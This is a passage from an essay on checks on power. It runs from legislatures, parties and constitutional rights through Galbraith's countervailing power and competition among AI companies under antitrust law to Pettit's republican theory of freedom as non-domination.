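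Checks have drawbacks even without collusion. A legislature divided into rival camps can keep officials from stealing but also fail to provide public goods such as sewers. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) compares a presidential system with a parliamentary one, where legislators have more reason to stick together and powers are less clearly separated. In its model, the parliamentary system wastes more money and favours the majority, but it comes closer to providing enough of the public goods that everybody uses.

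Adding a check does not necessarily bring more deadlock. *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes* (Stephenson and Nzelibe, 2010) models a president who can act alone, one who needs the legislature's assent, and one who may choose whether to ask for it. In the model, voters who suspect that the president is biased can compensate by rewarding some decisions and punishing others at the polls. They rely less on this crude method when the legislature acts as a check. Once voters adjust in this way, adding a veto player (a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy) need not make change less likely.

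### When politicians are loyal to a party

A political party can solve the problem that should keep the president and legislators from colluding. It outlasts any single deal and can use nominations, campaign money and future jobs to repay people who cooperate. Kurland observes that even the best-informed founders did not anticipate national parties.

In a well-known 2006 attack on Madison, *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians want to win elections and enact policies, and that voters seldom reward them for defending the powers of the Senate or the House. A senator usually gains more from the success of a president of the same party than from the Senate's independence. Congress therefore competes with the president when the opposing party controls it and cooperates when the president's party does. Since 1832, a single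 party has more often than not controlled all the elected branches at once, according to *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, an account of the article in New York University's *The Law School Magazine*.

The history of congressional oversight fits this quite well. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate investigation, the 1975 Church Committee on domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The president's opponents also controlled the House when it impeached Andrew Johnson in 1868, Bill Clinton in 1998, and Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021. These famous cases are weak evidence, though, because they leave out times when a committee chair quietly persuaded a president of the same party to drop a plan. Opponents also have a motive to investigate presidents who have done nothing wrong.

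Trump's 2021 impeachment shows how a party can punish members who break ranks. After his supporters attacked the Capitol and endangered members of Congress, ten of the 211 House Republicans voted to impeach him. Four of the ten did not run again in 2022 and four lost their party's primary, leaving two in the next House. All ten had the constitutional power to act and did not depend on the president for their appointment or pay, but their party could still retaliate through primary elections, which Madison had not planned for.

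*Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson 2023) argues that critics of Madison focus so much on conflict between parties that they underestimate conflict within them. One of the largest confrontations in American history took place within a party. In 1937, after a landslide re-election, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint up to six more Supreme Court justices. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended the plan. The Democrats of the time included conservative southerners with secure seats who owed Roosevelt little. A more uniform party would have had fewer such members, so Levinson and Pildes's argument is stronger for the disciplined parties of recent decades than for the whole period since 1832.

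South Korea provides a recent test under much greater pressure. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, so legislators knew at once what they had to stop. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers went to the Assembly, where staff blocked them with furniture while some legislators climbed the fence to get in. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

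The opposition already held a majority, as Levinson and Pildes would expect of a successful check. Eighteen members of Yoon's own party also voted against the decree. Party loyalty prevailed a few days later, when most of the party's members walked out of the first impeachment vote, leaving too few for it to pass. The second attempt, on 14 December, needed 200 votes and received 204, at least twelve of them from the president's party. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon unanimously in April 2025. The case counts against any simple version of Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's claim that legislatures and courts give way to the executive in emergencies, though few people believed that this emergency was real. All five conditions held on the night of the decree, though the last one barely did. If the soldiers had been quicker or more willing to use force, the Assembly could not have met to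 use its clear legal power.

### Why voters may want fewer checks

Some presidents have weakened the checks on their power with strong public support. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) give three cases. In Venezuela in 1999, 72% of voters supported a constitution that replaced two legislative chambers with one and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Similar reforms won 64% of the vote in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009.

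*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Ragnar Torvik, 2013) explains why voters might knowingly remove checks on power. In its model, a poor majority wants redistribution, and a rich, organised elite would like to prevent it by bribing politicians. Checks reduce what a president can take from office, which makes the president cheaper to bribe.

In the treasury example, an office that yields 10 a term is worth 100 in the long run, so landowners must offer a president about 100 to risk losing it by abandoning a popular land reform. If good checks have cut the yield to 1, they only have to offer about 10. Poor voters may reasonably prefer a president who steals some of the money but carries out the reform to one who looks honest but has been bribed by the landowners. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik expect this where institutions are weak, the elite is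 well organised and inequality is high. Bryan also considered inequality important, since he thought free government required fairly equal property.

The supporting case studies of the same three countries show that the model's explanation is possible, but they don't rule out others. Each vote covered a whole package of changes, and many people may have been voting for a popular president or against a discredited political class. The bargain is also risky for voters, because they give up a check in exchange for policies that a later president can drop. By then, voters may need the check to protect elections.

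Voters in rich democracies do not reliably defend checks. In *Democracy in America?*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between invented candidates who differed in party, policies and respect for democratic rules. A candidate might propose ignoring court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Most respondents disliked such behaviour, but Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of American voters would realistically give up their party or favourite policies to punish it. Those voters could decide a close race, but not one in a safe seat.

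### Rights with an organisation behind them

If neither politicians nor voters can be relied on, it is surprising that constitutions restrain anyone. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) compares the problem to that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His crew had orders to ignore him, but a state has no outside body to enforce its constitution. Levinson asks why a popular president would obey a limit that most citizens also wanted to ignore, and looks for the answer in the interests of powerful groups. For example, a governing party may leave the courts alone because it expects to lose an election one day and need their protection.

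Chafetz replied that Levinson's account, which rests on self-interest, leaves out morality. People may accept a constitutional decision that goes against them because they feel obliged to let the community govern itself, an idea Chafetz traces to Aristotle and finds among the American framers. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since a politician who obeys out of self-interest will usually claim to be acting on principle. But if a party becomes confident that it will never lose power, Levinson's account implies that its restraint should weaken, while a felt obligation could survive.

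Comparisons between countries show more directly when written limits hold. In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg combined global statistics with survey experiments and case studies. They distinguished rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form unions, political parties and religious groups, from rights they exercise on their own, such as free speech and freedom from torture. In an earlier article, they tested six political rights in more than 180 countries. Including the organisational rights in a constitution was associated with better treatment in practice, but including the individual rights was not.

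Their explanation resembles Madison's, with organisations in place of offices. A union whose members lose the right to strike has lawyers, money, a membership list and a strong reason to fight. Someone the police have beaten in a cell often has none of these, and the next victim may be a stranger. The difference might partly arise because countries with strong unions write union rights into their constitutions but would have respected them anyway. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they could not eliminate it, because countries don't adopt constitutions at random. They also concluded that even organised groups rarely stop a government determined to repress them, and they described constitutional rights as speed bumps that slow such a government down.

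Delay can matter if an election comes before the government has finished. *How democracies prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) used data going back to 1900 and counted 59 episodes of serious democratic decline since 1993, 36 of which ended democracy. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were better at both avoiding decline and surviving it. These measures come largely from experts' ratings, and an expert who thinks a democracy is healthy may also rate its courts more generously. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) found that about half of all declines since 1900, and 73% of those in the last thirty years, had turned into recoveries. In Poland, the opposition won the 2023 election after the government had spent eight years bringing the courts under its influence. The new government then struggled to undo the changes, partly because presidents allied with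 the old one could veto its laws.

Vigorous parliaments and independent high courts have usually developed rather late, after most aspects of real electoral accountability, and have built on progress elsewhere, including in civil society and the media. *The Accountability Sequence*, by Lindberg, Lührmann and Mechkova, traced this order across 173 countries from 1900 onwards, separating what the law provided from what happened in practice. The order does not prove causation, but it suggests that a new constitutional court will achieve little until parties can lose elections and newspapers can report a judge's dismissal.

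## Can one private power check another?

A company has no senate or supreme court to restrain it, but some of its suppliers, customers and workers are powerful too. In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that they often restrain big companies when competitors do not. *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the chapter that sets out this idea.

Economists since Adam Smith had relied on competition to check private power. A nineteenth-century mill owner who overcharged for cloth would lose customers to another mill, and one who underpaid would lose workers. By the 1950s, though, a handful of companies dominated many American industries. New firms found it hard to enter, and the existing ones tacitly agreed not to undercut one another. Even so, these companies did not seem to have complete power over Americans.

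Galbraith's explanation was countervailing power, private power that develops among a strong firm's customers or suppliers and restrains it. If a few tyre makers keep their prices high, a shop that buys tyres has a reason to grow big enough to bargain with them, to protect itself and to take a share of their profits. Galbraith thought this happened so regularly that people could generally rely on it. It works only if the tyre makers have profits to give up, and they would have little if they already competed hard.

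The big retail chains were among Galbraith's main examples of countervailing power. According to *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile Marxist review, he praised Sears for buying tyres at 29 to 40 per cent below the market price. A chain's strongest tactic against its suppliers is to start making the goods itself. It can also promise all its business to one manufacturer in return for a discount. Most often it keeps its suppliers unsure of future orders, which works because a factory that has planned its production around one huge customer loses heavily if the order goes elsewhere.

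Unions were the clearest case. In the early 1920s American steelworkers worked twelve-hour days, and 24 hours straight every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith thought the steel companies' own power did more to create the steelworkers' union than any organiser's talent. He pointed out that the strongest unions generally faced the strongest corporations, while farm labourers, whose employers were mostly small, had no significant union. In California, where there were large farms, workers kept trying to organise.

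The dates in the steel industry don't fit the theory very well. The companies' power gave workers a reason to organise long before they had the means to do so. U.S. Steel gave up the twelve-hour day in 1923, under pressure from President Harding and the public. It did not recognise a union until 1937, two years after Congress gave workers a protected right to organise.

Galbraith did leave a role for the state. In passages Vance quotes, Galbraith explained that farmers' selling cooperatives needed federal help because a farmer who stayed out could take advantage of the higher price without holding back any crops. He wrote that his theory "legitimatizes government support to countervailing power", and in a passage quoted in Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover*, he predicted that political disputes would increasingly be about whether the government should give this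 support. He also thought the government was wrong to prosecute the grocery chain A&P under the antitrust laws, because A&P restrained food manufacturers.

### Who keeps the savings?

George Stigler was one of the critics at a special session the American Economic Association held on Galbraith's book. In *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954), he asked why two powerful sides would eliminate monopoly profits instead of sharing them. If they shared them, the public would be no better off.

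A small example shows the problem. Suppose that each unit of some product costs 20 to make, that shops have no other costs, and that the public's demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number sold. A single supplier that sells through many competing shops earns

(P − 20)(100 − P),

which is highest halfway between 20 and 100, at a price of 60. The shops compete away any markup of their own, so consumers pay 60 and buy 40 units. The supplier makes 1,600.

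Now suppose that one giant chain replaces all the shops and forces the supplier's price down to 20. The chain faces the same customers and the same unit cost as the supplier did, so it also charges 60. The whole 1,600 moves from the supplier to the chain, and consumers gain nothing. They gain only if several chains can each get the low price and then have to compete for customers. The row for four chains below uses a standard model in which each chain decides how much to stock, taking the others' orders as given.

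| Arrangement | Wholesale price | Shop price | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Retailers' profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supplier, many competing shops | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| One supplier names its price to one giant chain | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| One giant chain forces the supplier down to cost | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Four rival chains, all buying at cost | 20 | 36 | 64 | 0 | 1,024 |
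| Many rival chains, all buying at cost | 20 | close to 20 | close to 80 | 0 | close to 0 |

A giant chain that cannot bargain makes things worse, because it adds a second markup and the shop price rises to 80. The two companies then make only 1,200 between them. At a shop price of 60 they would have 1,600 to divide, but neither has any reason to go lower. Alexander (2020) argues in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, that two neighbouring monopolists will quickly see this. They do not need an agreement, so American antitrust law cannot easily stop them. The president and legislature in the treasury example had the same opportunity when they could trust each other to split the 100.

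Later economic models mostly put the same condition on Galbraith's theory. *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen 2003) finds that a dominant retailer's bargaining power can lower shop prices, but that competition from smaller retailers is crucial for consumers to benefit. In the model in *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices* (Dobson and Waterson 1997), having fewer retailers lowers prices only if shoppers see the remaining ones as very close substitutes. Without that competition, prices can rise instead. Alexander cites studies of American health insurance in which more concentrated insurers paid hospitals less, while patients' premiums went up.

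Competition among suppliers also seems to matter. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, describes studies of medicines and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. A hospital chain can credibly threaten to switch drugs only if there is an alternative to buy.

Kirkwood (2012), in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, is more favourable to Galbraith. Retailers such as Walmart and Costco can play makers of well-known brands against one another, and Kirkwood finds that this often raises output and lowers prices. One discount can also lead other buyers to demand the same, until the suppliers' high prices collapse. But these retailers have rivals, so this is compatible with Chen's result. Galbraith too had assumed that retailing was easy to enter and that big shops feared losing customers. On his own account, then, competition had moved to retailing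 rather than disappeared, and countervailing power helped to pass its benefits along.

Stigler's objection is weaker against the case for unions. Steelworkers who win a shorter day benefit even if the price of steel does not fall. Galbraith conceded, however, that unions stop restraining employers when demand is very strong, because the two sides can then agree on higher wages and pass the cost on to customers.

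### Markets, break-ups and organised citizens

Other liberals wanted to disperse power without creating new concentrations of it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a millionaire neighbour, even one who is also an employer, has much less power over a person than the lowest official who can call on the state's force. People can usually leave an employer. Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), added that markets separate economic from political power, so one can offset the other. One of his examples was the Hollywood blacklist, under which film studios refused to employ suspected communists. Some blacklisted writers kept working under false names because producers wanted good scripts.

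The blacklist is an awkward example, since the studios created it themselves by agreeing not to compete for these writers. Hayek accepted a similar exception in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), writing that the owner of the only spring in an oasis could truly coerce other people. Markets protect people from private power to the extent that they offer alternatives.

In *Friedman on Galbraith and on Curing the British Disease*, Friedman (1977) complained that he knew of no serious scholar who had validated Galbraith's general picture of the world. In the book's preface, Arthur Seldon objected that Galbraith studied market failures but made no comparable study of government failures. An official who decides which weak groups deserve help may choose the ones with the best lobbyists. This is a fair warning about state support for countervailing power, but it applies to some extent to every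 remedy that needs a law.

Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who became a Supreme Court justice in 1916, preferred to keep private companies small, and he would have disagreed with Galbraith about A&P. When the Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could use taxes to hold back giant corporations if it thought they threatened equal opportunity. Antitrust used this way applies the division of power to companies, and it can be justified even when prices are not high. Kirat and Marty (2019), in *The Late Emerging Consensus Among American Economists on Antitrust Laws*, find a similar aim in the 1945 decision against the aluminium company Alcoa, which they read as an attempt to prevent improper uses of economic power rather than to promote efficiency.

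From the 1970s, American courts paid more attention to prices and efficiency. Brandeis's modern followers, among them Tim Wu and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, want to return to the older concern. In a 2017 article on Amazon, Khan argued that a company can charge low prices and still gain dangerous control over businesses that depend on it. One of her proposals was to stop dominant platforms from competing with the firms that use them.

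The pricing example partly supports the Brandeis view. Splitting the monopoly supplier into many competing firms would bring the price down towards 20 without anyone first building a giant chain. The split would be a bad idea if production needed a factory so expensive that only one firm could pay for it, because a price of 20 covers the cost of each unit but leaves nothing to pay for the factory.

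Small companies and cheap goods don't give poor people much influence over government. In *Constructing Countervailing Power*, the law professors Andrias and Sachs ask how law could help poor people organise and gain that influence. They cite an estimate that membership of America's old federated mass organisations fell by 60% between 1974 and 1994, and another that businesses account for more than three-quarters of spending on lobbying.

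Their proposal has six parts, which they illustrate with tenants. The law would:

- state outright that tenants may form unions;
- let the unions collect dues through rent payments, and give them information;
- guarantee places to meet, including on the landlord's property, free from surveillance;
- forbid landlords to evict tenants for taking part;
- make landlords bargain over rent and conditions, and give the unions a role in housing policy;
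- protect rent strikes and protests.

These provisions cover most of what a working check needs, including information, a way to block and protection against retaliation. A lone tenant who withholds rent risks eviction, but a landlord would find it harder to go without rent from two hundred flats. Some laws encourage organising less directly. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, cites the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which required American banks to serve their communities and so gave local groups something specific to demand.

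Andrias and Sachs don't say how strong such organisations should become. Stigler's worry could also apply if a tenants' union won low rents for its members by agreeing with the landlord to keep new tenants out. In *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing*, Sachs and Andrias (2024) later took up another problem with their proposal, arguing that passing laws that help weak groups organise requires movements that are already powerful.

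Where people have such rights, they can already use them to influence how companies adopt AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which Hollywood studios cannot require writers to use AI. The contract binds the studios but not the companies that make the AI systems.

### Do AI companies restrain one another?

Chipmakers sell to cloud companies, cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers, and the developers sell access to their models. Google comes closest to controlling the whole chain, since it designs chips, rents out computing power, trains leading models and can distribute them through its search engine and phones.

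Competition is strongest where developers sell to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer models that can do much of the same work, and a customer can often switch without rebuilding its product. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (about 750,000 words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of the fall came from better technology, but a monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving. In the pricing example, if the unit cost fell from 20 to nothing, the monopolist would cut its price only from 60 to 50.

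Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit prices. If an open model costs 20 to run and a developer's private model is worth 15 more to a customer, the developer cannot charge that customer more than 35. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open models. OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August. An open-weight model is also an unusually durable check, because its developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. But the developer can keep its next model private, and users still need chips to run the old one. If competition pushed prices down to the cost of running a model, nothing would be left to pay for training the next one.

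Customers mainly restrain conduct that affects them. A bank that buys an AI model cares about its price, its accuracy and the safety of the bank's data. The bank has much less reason to care whether the developer influences elections or sells surveillance tools to a foreign government. Rivalry between developers could lead them to rush their safety tests, and it may not last if a small lead in AI can grow into a large one.

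Large customers have much more leverage than small ones. Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, became less dependent on it in September 2025 by adding Anthropic's models to its office software. The coding company Windsurf had less leverage. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with a few days' notice. Individual users are in an even weaker position, and nobody bargains for them as A&P did for shoppers.

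Chips are the best test of Galbraith's theory because there is so much profit for buyers to take. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. As Galbraith would have expected, its largest customers have developed their own supply. Google and Amazon both design AI chips. OpenAI went further with a deal it made in October 2025 with Nvidia's rival AMD. OpenAI can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if it buys enough chips and AMD's share price rises far enough.

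But Galbraith also said countervailing power fails when buyers want more than sellers can supply, since a seller with a queue of customers doesn't have to give in to any of them. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its chips for cloud computing were sold out. In another passage that Vance quotes, Galbraith suggests that a buyer's best hope in such a market may be to form a coalition with the seller and agree on how to divide the returns.

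Many of the largest deals in AI look like such coalitions. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google were already both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. In a January 2025 report on earlier partnerships between AI developers and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights including shares of revenue, consultation or control rights, and access to sensitive business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

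A company that owns part of a rival has some reason to compete with it less aggressively. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. With that stake, if Google took a customer worth $100 in profit to Anthropic, the value of its stake would fall by about $14, so it would still have a strong incentive to compete. Dependence on a supplier for computing power is a greater danger, because a developer that offends its supplier may be unable to train its next model. Anthropic has reduced this risk by using several suppliers. The investments have also funded competition, since few new companies could otherwise have afforded to train models that rival Google's.

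### Antitrust and AI

Competition authorities have found these partnerships hard to fit into laws designed for mergers, because a supply contract can make one company dependent on another without any change of ownership. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since taken control, so there was no merger to investigate.

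The US Justice Department came closer to separating partners. After a court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, the department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic told the court that losing Google's investment would harm the company and weaken competition, and in March 2025 the department dropped the request. That September the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

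The European Commission has intervened over access to customers. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the service's terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, but kept its own. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and in February 2026 it said it intended to make Meta let rivals back in while the investigation continued.

These cases concern companies that shut out rivals or restrict them through contracts. Courts have sometimes broken up dominant companies that abused their position, as they did with AT&T, or forced them to open their businesses to competitors. But American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly won by making a better product, so a developer that pulled far ahead through better research alone could gain enormous power without giving the FTC or the Justice Department a case to bring.

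## Is unchecked power wrong if it is never abused?

American antitrust law generally permits a company to hold power that it won fairly and does not abuse. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, holds that such power can still wrong the people who live under it. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him, threatens to sell him or gives him an order he would mind obeying. The slave spends his days as he likes, but republicans say he is not free because he needs his master's permission for everything he does, even if he always has it.

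### From Roman slaves to a theory of freedom

The Romans treated freedom as a legal status. The *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of Roman legal writings, divides people into free and slave, and describes slaves as subject to someone else's dominion. A slave's master was called a *dominus*, the source of the English word "domination". A slave with a gentle *dominus* had a better life but was still legally a slave.

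The historian Quentin Skinner illustrates this in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) with Tranio, a slave in a comedy by Plautus. While his master is abroad for three years, Tranio feasts with the master's son, and nobody interferes with him. When the master returns, Tranio has to take refuge at an altar to escape punishment. He is spared only because a friend of the son persuades the master to relent.

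Skinner followed the idea from Rome to seventeenth-century England, where opponents of the Stuart kings objected to royal powers even when the king left them unused. Algernon Sidney, whom Charles II's government executed in 1683, wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Hobbes thought this was confused. Lucca had *libertas* written on its turrets, but he denied that its citizens had more freedom from public duties than people in Constantinople. Harrington replied that even the greatest official in Constantinople kept his head only as long as the sultan pleased, while a citizen of Lucca held his life and land under the law.

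The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Skinner with interpreting the classical tradition and the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit with trying to turn it into a doctrine for the present. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit contrasts his view with that of Jeremy Bentham, who held that every coercive law takes away some liberty, and of Bentham's associate William Paley, who thought that an absolute government might be no less free than the purest democracy. If freedom only means being left alone, Paley could be right, because an absolute ruler might interfere with people less than a parliament does.

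### Interference, arbitrary power and domination

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts by defining interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. Suppose a worker wants to write to a newspaper criticising the government. An employer could remove that option by intercepting the letter, or replace it with a worse one, writing and losing the job, by sacking any worker who writes such a letter. The employer could also misrepresent the option by falsely telling the worker that the newspaper no longer prints letters.

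Arbitrary power is power that its holder can use at will, without any check. Pettit distinguishes this from power that the holder uses badly. An employer may have excellent reasons for every dismissal and still have arbitrary power to dismiss, because the definition depends on what the employer is able to do, not on a moral judgement about the employer's conduct.

A person is dominated when another agent, whether a person or an organisation, has arbitrary power to interfere with them, even if the agent never uses it. The agent has to know it has the power, because nobody can use a power at will without knowing about it, but the person subject to it may not know. On this view, someone who discovers years later that a neighbour could have had him deported was less free at the time than he thought.

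Many people can interfere with trivial choices, such as which sandwich someone eats, so Pettit limits the serious complaint about unchecked power to the basic liberties. These are choices that people need in order to flourish in their own society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and managing their own affairs. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time. People can't all drive on whichever side of the road they like, or address a meeting whenever they like, so societies need traffic rules and rules of debate to turn driving and speaking into liberties that everyone can share. The list changes with technology and culture, and a modern citizen needs liberties that would have meant nothing to a Roman.

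Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" for how much protection these liberties need. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other's power to interfere. The test depends on what people have reason to feel, not what they do feel, so a timid person with strong legal protection passes and a slave who stares defiantly at his master fails. People with very unequal incomes can also pass. One citizen may travel by bus and another by private plane, provided the second cannot decide whether the first travels at all.

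The eyeball test does not require perfect protection. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to stop a rich person from using some powers. This makes the theory less demanding than its definition of domination suggests. But it also makes the theory less precise, because people will disagree about when fear is reasonable.

### Why goodwill is not enough

Pettit's main argument builds on an objection that Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, made to a view like Hobbes's. If people are free whenever nothing stops them from doing what they want, a prisoner can become free by learning to love prison. Berlin thought this absurd and argued that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will. In an earlier article,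 which Simpson quotes, Pettit argued that nobody can become free "by cozying up to the powerful" either.

The two cases differ because a prisoner who learns to love prison is still locked in, while a slave who charms his master may really get the door opened. The comparison works only if an open door that depends on someone's continuing favour is not fully open, which is the point in dispute. It is appealing because it explains why the slave has to charm his master at all.

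The employer's goodwill does not reduce the employer's power. If the goodwill ends, a law against sacking workers for their political opinions lets the worker sue. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in the blood, whether or not the person knows about them. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, acknowledge that no protection is total. The law can still make interference unlikely even when the powerful person wants to interfere.

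Criminal law gives people some protection from the unchecked power of others, and employment and consumer law protect people in weak positions. Other laws let people protect themselves, by divorcing a husband, joining a union or suing a company. Pettit also wants the state to provide social security and education, since a hungry person may have to accept a contract that puts him at another person's mercy.

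### Keeping the state from becoming the next master

A state strong enough to restrain employers and husbands can also dominate everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Roman republican tradition called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers that would make a state a master. It could refuse to let people leave, treat individuals however it liked without treating similar cases alike, or impose any laws it wanted as long as they applied to everyone. A constitutional right to emigrate deals with the power to trap people. Pettit relies on general, public laws applied by independent courts to stop officials from singling people out, but he doubts that these would work unless the constitution also divided power among bodies that check one another.

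The power to impose any uniform law is harder to remove, because somebody has to make the laws. Pettit argues that citizens must share control of the lawmakers. Elections give them some control, but give little to people who are always outvoted, so citizens also need to be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. For this they need free speech and association, and reliable information about what the government is doing. People will have trouble challenging the prison service, for example, if they cannot find out how many prisoners died in custody. Pettit therefore includes independent statistics bureaus and budget offices among the safeguards of freedom.

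People can have the power to contest a decision without having a veto over it. Pettit imagines a government that decides to build a prison near some people's homes. They may hate the decision, but if the system is fair, they have good reason to regard it as tough luck, because a fair process would have led to the same site even if nobody was hostile to them. He calls this the "tough-luck test". If the last five prisons had all been built in districts where the same minority lived, it would be hard to attribute a sixth there to bad luck.

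Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, doubts that an equal share of control is really control when the share is tiny. One voter among fifty million cannot direct the government. Pettit holds that nobody can ask for more than an equal share without dominating the others. This gives the voter a good reason to accept the arrangement, but it does not show that the voter has escaped the state's power. The voter's protection comes mainly from courts and fellow citizens who might act, which again raises Madison's question of who has the means and the motive to enforce a limit.

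### The case for being left alone

Dahl and Nexø credit Benjamin Constant and Berlin with codifying the contrast between freedom as taking part in self-government and freedom as the absence of interference. Constant, a Swiss-French politician and writer who had lived through the aftermath of the French Revolution, gave a famous lecture on this contrast in Paris in 1819. He said that citizens of the ancient republics voted on war and judged their magistrates in public, but the community could control almost everything about their private lives. Modern people, he argued, spend their days on work, trade and family, and want the state to leave them free to do so. He blamed much of the Revolution's violence on leaders who had tried to force the ancient kind of freedom on a modern country.

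Constant is closer to Pettit than this contrast suggests. He defined modern liberty to include protection from arrest or mistreatment at anyone's arbitrary will. He also warned that people absorbed in their private pleasures might give up their share of political power too easily.

Berlin disagrees with Pettit more sharply. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he described negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others, and argued that it was not necessarily connected with democracy. A liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of this liberty. Berlin suggested that original thinkers and minorities may have been persecuted less in the Prussia of Frederick the Great than in many democracies.

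Berlin kept the definition narrow so that people could see what they are giving up. Equality, security and self-government are all valuable, but a society that gives up some liberty to get them has still lost some liberty. Pettit's theory can obscure such losses. Under it, a convict in prison can keep the status of a free person, as long as the convict lives under the same fair system of law as everyone else. It is more natural to say, with Berlin, that the convict has lost freedom and that the state needs a good reason for taking it away.

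The political theorist Judith Shklar gave the liberal view a different foundation in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989). She started from cruelty, which she considered the worst thing people do to one another, and the fear it causes. She argued that adults should be able to make decisions about their lives "without fear or favor", as far as is compatible with the same freedom for others. She assumed that some officials will behave lawlessly and brutally most of the time unless somebody stops them, so she wanted divided power, the rule of law and strong private associations.

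Shklar can support many of the same institutions as Pettit without having to claim that a happy slave is unfree. She can object to slavery because masters are so often cruel, and because nobody can pick out the kind ones in advance. Her liberalism is also better at setting priorities. A government with limited time and money should deal with violent police officers before benevolent employers with too much discretion. She is less clear about what to say to someone whose master really is kind and who is not afraid.

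### Does only the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a careful theory of freedom as non-interference can explain whatever is right in the republican theory. In Simpson's summary of the argument, a person's freedom depends on how much interference they can expect over time. Most slaves could expect a great deal, and even a kind master might change or die. Carter and Kramer see no loss of freedom when a person can expect no interference. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule everyone around him but prefers to live alone. The giant dominates his neighbours in Pettit's sense, but it is hard to name anything they are not free to do.

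A hypothetical example shows where the two sides disagree. In one village, a private owner supplies the water and can cut off any household at will. The owner is hostile to a given household on 2% of days and cuts it off on half of those, or 1% of all days. In another village, a regulated service supplies the water. Its managers are hostile just as often but cannot act on their hostility, and its pipes fail on 1% of days.

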